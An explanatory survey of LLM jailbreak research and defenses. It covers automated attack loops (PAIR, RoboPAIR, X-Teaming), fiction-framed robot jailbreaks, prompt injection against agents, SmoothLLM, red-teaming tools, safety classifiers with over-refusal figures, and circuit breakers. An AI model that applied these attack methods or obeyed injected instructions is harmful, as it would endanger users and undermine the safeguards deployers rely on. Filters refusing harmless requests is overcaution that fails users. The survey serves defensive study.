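Robey's lecture compares attacks by the access they need, whether they search over tokens or readable prompts, and whether they run automatically. GCG is automatic but needs the model's gradients and produces gibberish. Handwritten jailbreaks are readable and work on closed models, but someone has to write them. This leaves a gap for an automatic method that writes readable prompts and needs only black-box access.

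*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called PAIR, for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. It uses one language model to attack another, automating the kind of trial and error a persistent person might try on a chatbot. The attacking model proposes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the reply and the score and revises its prompt. Several of these conversations can run at once.

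PAIR requires very little access to the target model. The attacker sends text and reads replies, as any customer can, and doesn't need GPUs, the processors that run large models, because other companies rent out models over the internet. In a January 2025 talk, *Would you trust AI to control this robot?*, Robey put the average at about 50 queries to the target per jailbreak, somewhat more than the PAIR paper's title suggests. By comparison, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) puts GCG's default at about 256,000 queries for a single suffix.

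PAIR's advantage is a little smaller than that comparison suggests. GCG's queries can run on the attacker's own copy of an open model, where no one is watching, whereas PAIR's go to the target, and a company could notice 50 variations on a harmful request and close the account. Each round also uses the attacking model and the judge, so 50 queries to the target require roughly 150 model calls, which almost anyone could still afford.

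The method also needs a capable attacking model that won't refuse the task, and Robey notes that results depend on which model the attacker chooses. Finding a suitable one is not very difficult. Siva Reddy (2025), in *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, excels at writing jailbreaks for other models and is itself very easy to misuse. The judge also affects results, because the search stops at a useless reply if the judge is too lenient and continues past a real success if it is too strict.

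PAIR worked well in 2023 against GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini, but did poorly against Llama 2 and the first two versions of Claude. In his lecture, Robey attributes this resistance to the safety training of Llama 2 and Claude. Chao, Robey and colleagues suggested that an attacker might need to adjust PAIR by hand for such models.

### SmoothLLM, step by step

The best-known defense from the same group starts with an observation about GCG. Its suffixes are fragile. Without a defense, they succeeded against Vicuna 98 percent of the time, but changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random could push the rate below 1 percent. A defender doesn't know which part of a prompt is the suffix, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt:

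1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a fixed percentage q of the characters in each copy at random. The defender can insert new characters, swap existing ones for others, or overwrite one continuous patch.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Use a judge to label each reply as jailbroken or not.
5. Take the majority verdict and return one of the replies that agrees with it.

The idea comes from randomized smoothing, with typing errors in place of noise on an image.

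If the defense's judge could reliably recognize a harmful reply, the defender could check the model's ordinary reply and skip the altered copies. But a judge that takes little compute may only recognize refusals, and one reply that isn't a refusal is weak evidence of an attack, because harmless questions get such replies too. The copies help separate the two cases. A harmless question usually still gets an answer after a few typing errors, while a GCG prompt usually turns back into a plain harmful request, which the model refuses.

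To see what the vote adds, suppose there are 11 copies and each independently resists the attack with probability 0.7. The defense succeeds if at least six resist:

Σ (from t = 6 to 11) C(11, t) · 0.7ᵗ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵗ ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies resist. The vote raises the chance of resisting from 70 to about 92 percent. Voting can also lower that chance. If each copy resists 40 percent of the time, a majority resists only about 25 percent of the time.

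For a single prompt, it is fair to assume the copies' results are independent, because the defense alters each copy separately. The assumption fails when 0.7 is an average over different prompts. Suppose 70 percent of attack prompts fail on every altered copy and the other 30 percent succeed on every one. A single copy then resists 70 percent of the time on average, and so does a vote among 11 copies or 1,000. Real attacks fall between full independence and this extreme. A garbled suffix depends on its exact characters and tends to break when altered, but a harmful request presented as fiction keeps its meaning despite a few typos, so its copies tend to succeed together. A judge that consistently misreads a certain kind of reply also makes the copies' results correlated.

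### The 2023 results and their guarantee

SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1 percent on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt. With only two copies and a tenth of the characters swapped, the rate dropped from 98 to 13.9 percent on Vicuna and from 52 to 3.1 percent on Llama 2. The results were less consistent against PAIR, whose prompts are readable. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

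Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. GCG needs gradients, and the defense's random character edits don't have any, so they attacked a smoother substitute for the defense and transferred the results to the real one. This was reasonable, but it may have failed as much because the substitute was poor as because the defense was strong.

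The defense makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent when the defense used 20 copies of each prompt with 5 percent of the characters altered. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoided the loss on a different benchmark. But its rule, as written, would return the model's answer to the original attack prompt whenever at least one altered copy failed to jailbreak the model. That would defeat the purpose of the defense, so the description probably contains a mistake.

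Their paper also offers a guarantee. It assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The chance α that one copy resists is then the chance that the random edits change at least k characters of the suffix. The probability that the defense succeeds is

Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

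This is the calculation for 11 copies in general form, with a tie counting in the defender's favor.

The average prompt in their Llama 2 experiment had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10 percent of the characters means 16 edits, about nine of them in the suffix. A suffix that fails after five changes will almost always break, but one that fails only after 12 will survive about nine times in ten, and the vote will then favor the attacker.

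The certificates for image classifiers are more reliable than SmoothLLM's guarantee because they cover every perturbation within a known radius. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only when the attack, which the attacker chooses, meets a certain condition.

### How SmoothLLM has held up

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable condition and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, attack success decayed gradually and never quite reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, they fitted the curve

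success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. The rate is about 4 percent after six changes and levels off at 1.3 percent however many more there are. They therefore replace the condition with a looser one, under which the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. The resulting guarantee is weaker but closer to what models do. It also depends on measurements of attacks that already exist, so a new kind of attack needs a new curve. They tested only two models with 7 billion parameters, assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the defense, and name the independence of the random edits as a further limitation.

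In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), including Robey, replaced typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by damaging each copy and then repairing it with a rewrite. They compared the methods on several models, and the table gives their results for the newest, Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns show attack success rates, and the last column shows accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

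| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 32% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Here, SmoothLLM halved the model's ability to follow instructions and stopped few of the readable attacks. Lin and colleagues say the model follows instructions less well because the damaged text is unlike anything it saw in training. In one of their examples, a user asks for a letter entirely in lowercase, but the model answers the damaged request with a letter that uses ordinary capitals. Lin and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals, which usually favors the new method. But the drop in instruction following is consistent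 with the decline in performance that Robey and colleagues had reported on a smaller scale.

An adaptive version of PAIR, aimed directly at the defended model, raised the attack's success rate against SmoothLLM from 52 to 60 percent on Vicuna and from 34 to 40 percent on GPT-3.5. So the 2023 finding that adaptive attacks were no stronger holds for the version of GCG that Robey and colleagues tried, but not for attacks in general.

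The guarantee in Lin and colleagues' title is modest. They prove that a majority of N copies will resist with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy resists with probability of at least

½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, the bound requires each copy to resist with a probability of about 0.89. They call the bound tight, but the exact calculation shows that 0.7 is enough. More importantly, the theorem describes how voting behaves once the defense is working, and doesn't establish that any copy resists that often.

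### Benchmarks and judges

With SmoothLLM in place, GCG succeeded against Vicuna less than 1 percent of the time in one paper and 8.6 percent of the time in another. Such differences are hard to interpret unless researchers test the same prompts on the same models with the same judge. In a lecture in early 2024, Robey listed a benchmark in preparation that was meant to help with this.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that stores the attack prompts researchers submit, so that others can rerun them, and publishes a leaderboard of attacks and defenses. It accepts white-box, black-box and adaptive attacks as well as any defense, and scores them all with the same measures. Researchers can run it entirely on rented models. The prompt archive seems the most valuable part, because Hassani and Robey helped write PAIR, SmoothLLM and the benchmark, and outsiders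 can use the stored prompts to check the results without relying on those two researchers.

A weakness of a fixed archive is that a defense can do well against the stored prompts because nobody wrote them with that defense in mind. *JailbreakBench* accepts adaptive attacks for this reason, but someone has to build one for each new defense.

The other difficulty is that the judge can mistake a failed attack for a successful one. Robey and colleagues noticed that, with few copies, damaging the prompt more heavily sometimes raised the measured success rate, although it should have broken the attack more thoroughly. The model had been replying that the question was a string of unrelated words. Several common judges count such a reply as a jailbreak, presumably because it doesn't look like a refusal.

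How closely a judge has to agree with people depends on the attack success rate it is measuring. Suppose a judge matches human opinion on 90 percent of replies and makes mistakes equally often in both directions. If half of all attacks succeed, the errors cancel and the judge also reports half. If only 1 percent succeed, it reports almost 11 percent, nearly all of them false alarms. A reported rate below 1 percent therefore rules out many false alarms, but a judge that misses harmful replies could produce the same figure. A single agreement score doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed harmful replies, so a paper should report the two separately.

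People also disagree with each other about borderline replies, and no automated judge can agree with all of them.

### Robots

Robey defines a robotic jailbreak as an algorithm that finds prompts which cause a robot controlled by a language model to perform harmful physical actions. Examples in the January 2025 talk include colliding with a person, entering a forbidden area, blocking an emergency exit and spying on someone.

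Robey and colleagues attacked three systems: Dolphins, a language model for driving; the Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle; and the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog. Their method, RoboPAIR, uses the same loop as PAIR and adds a syntax checker, because a robot's controller accepts only certain commands. The checker scores whether the robot could execute the target model's reply, and the attacking model uses that score along with the judge's.

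In one demonstration, the model controlling the Jackal refused a plainly violent task, but when the same task was presented as part of a fictional story, it searched for people and planned how to approach them. Fiction was already the most common kind of handwritten jailbreak for ChatGPT in 2023. An unpleasant story from a chatbot does little harm unless someone acts on it, so the same attack is more dangerous against a robot, which can act on the story directly.

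Jailbreaks are also harder to judge on robots, because a judge that reads only the text can't always tell whether an action is harmful. "Walk forward one meter and sit down" is a harmless sentence, but whether the action is safe depends on what the robot is carrying and who is standing in front of it. Robots do make one kind of false success easier to rule out. A reply that begins agreeably and then becomes nonsense may count as a successful jailbreak of a chatbot, but a syntax checker would reject it as a robot command.

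Defenses designed for chat don't transfer easily to robots. SmoothLLM would have to finish its vote before the robot moved. Lin and colleagues' related method took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for one. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 100 meters in 7.7 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but require more hardware. The typing errors that SmoothLLM adds also suit written instructions better than the camera images that driving models rely on.

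George Pappas's group at the University of Pennsylvania, which helped develop SmoothLLM, has since built RoboGuard. It imposes rules on what a robot may do, much like the fixed security rules that Xiao taught at NAACL 2024. The rules apply to the robot's actions, where the harm would occur, and can work even after the language model has been jailbroken. Robey favors several overlapping defenses, according to an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

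### Software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. The ICML abstract gives the example of an agent that violates its user's privacy, and lists self-replication and power-seeking as possible worst-case targets of future attacks. The last two were speculative, as the tutorial's documented cases mostly involved chatbots and robots.

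An agent can be less likely to refuse harmful requests than the chatbot it is built on. Siva Reddy found that models that resist ordinary jailbreaks still carry out harmful tasks when the request is framed as an agent's workflow. One plausible reason is that safety training consists mostly of conversations, and a step in a workflow doesn't look like one. This would be a case of mismatched generalization, the explanation taught at ACL 2024. An attacker can also split a harmful goal into subtasks and combine tools to achieve it, according to slides from an ACL (2025) tutorial.

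The judge then needs to examine the whole sequence of actions, because it may pass every step if it scores each one separately. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email are both normal for an office assistant, but emailing the list to a stranger is a leak.

A stranger can also attack an agent through prompt injection. PAIR can in principle search for injected text as well as direct requests, since its loop only requires observing what the agent does. But a stranger who sends an email usually can't see how someone else's assistant responds, so the attacker may have to build a copy of the agent to practice on.

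By 2026, advice to engineers had moved toward limiting the damage from successful attacks. The PyCon DE talk *Before You Ship Your Agent* recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, isolating their tools and passwords, and designing systems to contain attacks rather than prevent every one. This makes sense given how often the defenses above let attacks through. A jailbreak that succeeds 10 percent of the time does much less harm if the agent can't send files to outsiders.

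### Had the leading models become robust?

According to the ICML abstract, research on attacks and defenses had made models safer, and OpenAI's o-series and Anthropic's Claude 3 models "demonstrate significant robustness against a variety of jailbreaking attacks." Claude 3.5 was the standard for resistance to jailbreaks in a paper on safety training at ICML's *Oral 5A Safety and Security*, a session that Hassani moderated.

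PAIR had already struggled against Claude in 2023, so robustness was not entirely new. Newer models were also not consistently more robust. In Lin and colleagues' tests without a defense, GCG succeeded 95.2 percent of the time on Vicuna, 49.4 percent on Llama 2 and only 19.4 percent on the newer Qwen2.5. But AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 60 percent of the time on Qwen2.5 and 31 percent on Llama 2. How much safety training a model gets, and against which attacks, seems to matter more than its age. Lin and colleagues tested no o-series or Claude model, so their results don't directly test the abstract's claim.

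Evidence from 2026 supports part of it. OpenAI used automated attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to be more resistant to prompt injection.

Attackers continued to get past safeguards, though. In a February research talk, Angell (2026) described attackers who call Google's Gemini from inside their own programs to rewrite code, and said that most such misuse relies on some kind of jailbreak. The image-editor attacks presented at ICML in July 2026 succeeded most of the time against two leading commercial products.

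The claim was therefore fair for chat models facing familiar text attacks, the setting in which most researchers had measured robustness up to 2025. It was less reliable for images and agents. The abstract includes the caveat that acceptable safety "remains a work in progress."

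## ACL 2025: guardrails and security for deployed systems

A company that puts a chatbot on its website also runs databases, filters, login pages and hidden instructions to the model, and an attacker can target any part of this system. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025) covered such deployed systems in a half-day tutorial at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025.

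Seven of the ten presenters worked at NVIDIA, one of them as an intern. NVIDIA makes several of the tools they taught, including garak, which tests models, and NeMo Guardrails, which protects them. The tutorial is therefore more practical than the previous year's ACL tutorial, and a little closer to a product demonstration.

### Differences from conventional security

Security specialists traditionally count something as an attack only if it exposes secrets, makes data unreliable or stops a system from running. Under that definition, a chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves has no security problem. *LLM Security*, the slides for this part, uses a broader definition from SIGSEC, the ACL's special interest group on security, which Derczynski leads. It covers any failure of a language model in use, the conditions that lead to it and the ways to reduce it. This definition includes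 almost every bad answer, so it doesn't help much in deciding which failures need fixing urgently.

A conventional exploit tends to work every time against a vulnerable program, though some exploits depend on timing and often fail. An attack on a language model gives different output on each try, and most attacks have success rates well above 0 but well below 100 percent. A tester therefore has to repeat an attack many times to check a repair. After 300 failures in a row, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the attack's success rate is below about 1 percent.

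Success also depends on what the attacker asks for. In conventional security, an attacker who manages to run code on a machine can usually run any code. With a language model, the same jailbreak may work for one request and fail for another. If an attack works 80 percent of the time for one kind of request and never for a second kind, its success rate on a test set with equal numbers of both will be 40 percent, which isn't accurate for either kind.

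Researchers also have to decide whether they are testing a model or a system. A model is roughly the weights, the number format that stores them and the code that runs them. A system is the model plus everything around it. According to *LLM Security*, OpenAI responds to some weaknesses in ChatGPT within days by changing the surrounding software, so a researcher who repeats an experiment a week later may be testing a different system under the same name. Running downloaded open weights with a standard library comes close to testing the model alone.

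For the people who use a product, though, the system matters more. *LLM Safety* (2025), another set of slides from the ACL 2025 tutorial, gives the example of a customer service chatbot. An attacker could hide a prompt injection in an order comment, a product manual or a free-text field on a purchase order. The system may also have ordinary flaws that safety training can't fix, such as a missing access check that lets one customer read another's records in a database.

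### Benchmarking and discovery

A benchmark, such as the ICML group's archive of jailbreaks, should give the same result every time so that researchers can compare models. Over time it goes out of date and developers overfit to it. Discovery means looking for failures nobody knew about. Its tools change constantly, and its results are comparable only for a while. *LLM Security* treats a single success as enough to show that a failure exists.

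The ICLR blog post *do not write jailbreak papers* compares jailbreak research to the old competition on ImageNet, and argues that most new papers look alike and no longer teach the field much about vulnerabilities.

The distinction is useful, but a team with limited time needs to know how often a failure happens as well as whether it can happen. A flaw that appears in one in ten conversations is usually more urgent than an equally harmful one that appears in one in a million. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives this as a reason to test at scale. Discovery also can't establish that one defense is better than another, because that requires testing both against the same attacks.

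The slides include a rough timeline of how new attacks spread. On the first day, a small group shares a demonstration in a Discord chat or a private red-teaming channel. Within a week it reaches social media, and the major providers tend to react by then. Preprints appear after 30 to 90 days, often presenting as new what practitioners already knew. Peer-reviewed papers follow after 100 to 400 days or more, with fuller tests on several models. Tutorials draw mostly on preprints and papers, so their examples may be months behind current attacks, and they are more useful for learning about lasting kinds of weakness than about the latest threats.

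### The disclosure rule

Someone who finds a new attack has to decide when to publish it. Publishing immediately helps attackers, but if researchers never publish, developers have less reason to fix anything. After decades of argument, conventional security settled on a compromise in which the researcher tells the developer, allows a fixed time for a repair, commonly 30 to 90 days, and then publishes the details and gets credit for the finding.

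*LLM Security* reports that ACL venues have required coordinated disclosure since April 2025. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) confirms this in a section that took effect on April 25, 2025. Authors must try to contact the developers at least 30 days before the work first appears anywhere, including on a preprint server. This period may overlap with peer review. Authors must also record whom they contacted, how and when, and the dates of any replies. Derczynski helped write both the policy and the tutorial.

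The rule is narrower than the slide suggests and applies only to a specific adversarial technique that nobody has published before. Authors don't have to wait if a model behaves badly without an adversarial technique or in response to a known one. A study that translates harmful requests into other languages would probably fall outside the rule, since researchers described that weakness in 2023.

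Thirty days is plenty of time for a company that can change its chatbot in a week. That time is less useful for open models, because a developer can release a repaired version but can't recall copies already downloaded. The policy also doesn't specify how many developers the authors must contact when an attack works on many models.

Many developers are also hard to reach. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Policies generally covered data access and model extraction but often excluded jailbreaks, the subject of much of the research that the ACL rule governs. Barton-Cooper adds in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that independent researchers may have to sign agreements that stop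 them from publishing. They may also face legal risk, because testing for harmful outputs violates developers' terms of use. The ACL rule does not protect researchers from either problem.

### Scoring a model with garak

garak is an open-source program that tests a language model with little supervision. *garak* (2024) compares it to Nmap, a tool that finds computers on a network by sending them packets and analyzing the responses. In garak, a probe sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector analyzes the replies. A generator is the connection to the model or system under test, and a buff modifies prompts before they go out. By the time of the tutorial, garak had more than 150 attacks and could connect to models in more than 30 ways.

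Each pairing of a probe with a detector gives a pass rate, which is 100 percent minus the attack success rate. It is hard to know what to make of a pass rate of 67 percent, since some attacks fool almost every model and others fool almost none. garak therefore compares the result with those of a reference group of recent models:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

If the group's mean is 80 percent and its standard deviation is 10 points, a score of 67 percent gives

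z = (67 − 80) / 10 = −1.3

The model is 1.3 standard deviations worse than average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 90 percent of comparable models would do better. On a harder probe, where the group averages 50 percent with the same spread, a score of 67 percent would be 1.7 standard deviations above average.

garak's *Calibration* page explains how its developers choose the reference group. They want small, medium and large models, with no more than two from any provider, and prefer open weights because these are easier to test. The slides add a limit of 12 months on a model's age. A z between −0.125 and +0.125 counts as "competitive", above +1 as much better than average, and below −1 as much worse. If every model in the group gets the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the division fails, so garak sets a minimum value for it.

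A relative score shows whether a developer is keeping up with competitors, but it doesn't measure how well a model resists attacks. A model that blocks only 30 percent of attempts can have an excellent z-score if the others block 10 percent. Conversely, if a group averages 97 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model that blocks 91 percent gets −2, and a perfect one gets only +1. Pass rates near 100 percent can't follow a normal distribution well, which is presumably why garak also reports a statistical test of how closely the group's scores fit one.

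garak can also combine everything into one number from 1 to 5. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page describes the steps. The program grades each pass rate and each z from 1 to 5 and keeps the lower of the two grades. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades for the most important probes, does the same for a second tier, and averages the two results with double weight on the first.

The harmonic mean makes a single serious failure count heavily. Suppose a model gets grades of 5, 5 and 1 in the first tier. The ordinary mean is about 3.7, but the harmonic mean is

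3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) ≈ 2.1

With a second-tier result of 4, the final score is (2 × 2.1 + 4) / 3, or about 2.8.

The same page warns users never to rely on this number in place of the full report. It also says that scores will change with each version of garak, usually for the worse, because the tests change. That follows from treating the work as discovery, but a manager who wants to know whether a product has become safer since last year will have to run the same version of garak on last year's release and the current one.

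### What PyRIT adds

*LLM Security* calls PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), Microsoft's open-source kit, "power armour" for red teamers. PyRIT gives testers parts for building an attack on a particular product, whereas garak runs a large set of ready-made tests.

A PyRIT test starts from a dataset of prompts, templates or images. Converters translate, rephrase or otherwise change them, and an orchestrator manages the conversation and any uploaded files. The target is the model or system under test, and a scoring engine evaluates the replies. A tester can replace any of these parts, for instance to try the same attack in another language or on a product that accepts images.

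*PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team had used the tool in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot assistants and Phi-3 models. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, PyRIT moved the team from entirely manual testing to manual testing with automated support. So someone who wants a quick check of a new model would probably start with garak, while a team with a specific worry about its own product would get more from PyRIT.

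### Safety classifiers

The safety slides from the ACL 2025 tutorial give several reasons not to rely on safety training alone. The naive method is to collect unsafe requests and train the model to answer them with stock refusals, but the model may learn surface patterns. For example, it might refuse a dangerous question in conversation but answer the same question in a multiple-choice format, or refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word.

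NeMo Guardrails adds further checks, called rails, around the model. Input rails check what the user writes, and output rails check the reply. Retrieval rails check documents the system looks up, execution rails check calls to outside programs, and dialog rails control the course of the conversation.

A safety classifier can serve as an input or output rail. It is usually a language model that takes a written policy and a conversation as input and predicts whether the user or the chatbot broke the policy. Older filters looked for abuse in posts people wrote to each other. Chatbot conversations need different training data, because a harmful request may look polite and a harmless one may look alarming. Modern datasets label the request and the reply separately. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also labels whether the reply was a refusal, which helps researchers measure over-refusal.

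*WildGuard* (2024) includes a test of several classifiers as chatbot filters. The researchers used 2,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts in a similar style. If a filter flagged the prompt or the reply, the system returned a refusal. They tried each filter on Tulu-2, an open model with little resistance to jailbreaks, and on a version of it with extra safety training. GPT-4 judged whether each reply complied or refused.

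| Filter | Attack success, Tulu-2 | Over-refusal, Tulu-2 | Attack success, safety-trained | Over-refusal, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.1% |

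The tutorial's chart of these results labels both versions of Aegis-Guard as the defensive one, so a listener could not have told which was which. The difference matters to a developer choosing between them, because the defensive version stops many more attacks but refuses about one harmless prompt in six.

WildGuard does best by a wide margin, though the test favors it. WildGuard was trained partly on attacks from WildTeaming, a method that collects jailbreak tactics from real conversations and recombines them, and the test prompts came from the same method. The over-refusal test used 250 harmless prompts, so 0.4 percent is a single prompt, and WildGuard's advantage over Llama-Guard2 there could easily be chance.

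Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent can matter in a busy service. If a chatbot gets a million requests a day and one in a thousand is an attack, then at the rates for Tulu-2, WildGuard would stop about 770 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and block about 4,000 harmless requests. The real number of false alarms should be lower, since most people don't phrase their questions like jailbreaks. But attacks are rare enough that most of what a filter blocks may well be harmless.

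*LLM Security* compares guardrails to aircraft engines, which have separate systems for detecting fire, vibration and loss of oil pressure. Such layers give the most protection when they fail independently. WildGuard let through about 3 percent of the attacks that succeeded on ordinary Tulu-2. If its mistakes were independent of the safety-trained model's, adding it to that model should have cut attack success from 2.3 percent to about 0.07 percent. Attack success fell only to 0.7 percent. The two defenses apparently miss many of the same prompts, which is not surprising, since the model's extra safety training also used WildTeaming data. Unlike an engine fire, an attacker can also study the defenses and look for prompts that get past every layer.

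People don't fully agree on what counts as harmful either. When three annotators labelled WildGuard's test data, their agreement on harm was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for replies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Companies also want different policies. The ACL 2025 slides on safety describe a game studio that allows bloody battles and a children's publisher in the Middle East that forbids any mention of alcohol. A classifier with one fixed definition of harm will be wrong for at least one of them. The presenters call custom policies an open problem.

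Some harms appear only across several replies. A white man is a reasonable result for one picture of a chief executive, but if ten pictures all show white men, the model is biased. A filter that checks each picture separately can't detect this. The slides recommend balancing the training data instead.

### Keeping a conversation on topic

A bank's chatbot can embarrass the bank without saying anything dangerous, for example by giving medical advice. The *Dialogue Rails* (2025) slides mention a chatbot on Air Canada's website that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honor. A classifier for violence or hate would not have flagged that answer.

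One remedy is to give the conversation a fixed structure. In NeMo Guardrails, a developer writes short flows for expected situations. If an employee asks how many sick days they get, a language model first summarizes the question as "ask about sick leave policy". The program finds the matching flow, searches the personnel documents and passes the result to the model, which writes the answer. Rasa, another toolkit, limits the model further. The model turns the user's words into simple commands, and an ordinary program carries them out. This makes tasks such as money transfers predictable, but developers have to write the flows, and users often ask for things the developers didn't expect.

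Developers can also train a model to stay on topic. NVIDIA's CantTalkAboutThis dataset has 1,080 artificial conversations covering 60 scenarios in each of nine fields, such as health and taxes. Each comes with instructions about what the assistant may discuss. Another model inserts distractors, questions that lead away from the subject. A sudden question about the Wright brothers after a flight booking is easy to catch, but it is harder when a customer asks about flights to Miami and then how to get a pilot's license, because the second question seems to follow from the first. Models trained on this data handled human-written distractors significantly better than general-purpose models, including commercial ones.

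A separate guard model can check the assistant's replies against the company's rules. CONSCENDI, a method for training one, takes a conversation that breaks a rule and replaces only the offending reply with an acceptable one. The guard trains on both versions, so it has to learn which detail breaks the rule. The trained guard was more accurate than GPT-4, even in situations left out of its training, but the tests covered only flights, restaurants and buses.

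### Attacks spread over several turns

Most of the attacks covered at ACL 2024 fit into one message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker starts with harmless questions about a subject and moves gradually toward the forbidden request, using the model's earlier answers as context. PAIR, the automated attack from the ICML tutorial, also takes several rounds, but it uses them to improve a single prompt.

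Such attacks are hard to stop because each message may look acceptable. A filter that reads only the latest message will miss where the conversation is heading, and one that reads the whole history needs more computation and has more chances to raise a false alarm. The model's own earlier answers may also make it more likely to keep complying, as Shayegani and colleagues' account of conflicting objectives predicts.

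The ACL 2025 tutorial's slides on dialogue cite a study in which multi-turn attacks had the highest success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. People wrote the multi-turn attacks, but the attacks used for comparison were automated, so the difference reflects human skill as well as the number of turns. Multi-turn attacks can now be automated too. In X-Teaming, one model plans a conversation, another conducts it and a third scores the replies. If the score drops, an optimizer rewrites the prompt, and if every step of the original plan fails, the planner adds new steps. In the same paper, training models on the resulting conversations made them safer against both single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

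The WildGuard comparison used single prompts, so its 2.4 percent gives little idea of how the filter would do against a patient attacker.

### Steering the model's activations

The defenses in ACL 2025's *Inference-Time Steering for Safety* (2025) slides work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The simplest uses the refusal direction r, which Yin and colleagues also used to study jailbreaks. A defender can push the model toward refusing by adding that direction to an activation h:

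h′ = h + α · r

The number α sets the strength of the push. Applying the push to every request would cause over-refusal, so most methods first use a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict whether the request is harmful. Such methods help most on models with weak safety training. They do worse on requests unlike those used to build them, and on harmless questions that sound harmful. SafeSwitch, a more selective method, intervenes only if one probe classifies the request as harmful and a second predicts that the model will comply.

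Circuit breakers change the model through a short period of training. The developer collects harmful replies and harmless ones, then trains the model to scramble its activations on the first set and preserve them on the second. One version minimizes

a · max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + b · ‖h_old − h_new‖

The first term applies to harmful replies. The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new activation away from the old one. The second term applies to harmless replies and keeps the activations where they were. The numbers a and b balance the two goals. After this training, a jailbroken model that begins a harmful answer should become incoherent. Because the method targets the harmful output itself, the developer doesn't, in principle, need to predict the attack.

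Circuit breakers did better than steering vectors on a wide range of attacks without much over-refusal, though according to the slides, the training and test data may overlap. Leo Schwinn and a colleague then reached a 100 percent attack success rate against circuit breakers by changing the settings of an existing attack. The attack requires white-box access because it alters the vectors that represent words inside the model, and the altered vectors may not correspond to any text a person could type. Its success shows that the harmful ability is still in the model, which is a serious problem for open weights, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot behind a website is vulnerable.

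Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, many of them interpretable. Researchers found a feature linked to refusal and fixed it at a high value. This made the model safer against single-prompt and multi-turn attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests, became much less helpful and made more factual errors. Sparse autoencoders also take a lot of compute, and in one with 34 million features, 65 percent of the features never activated.

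None of these methods yet works well for complicated rules such as "do not recommend medical treatment". In a benchmark on 500 simpler concepts, writing an instruction in the prompt was very competitive with steering.

### Training to reason about the policy

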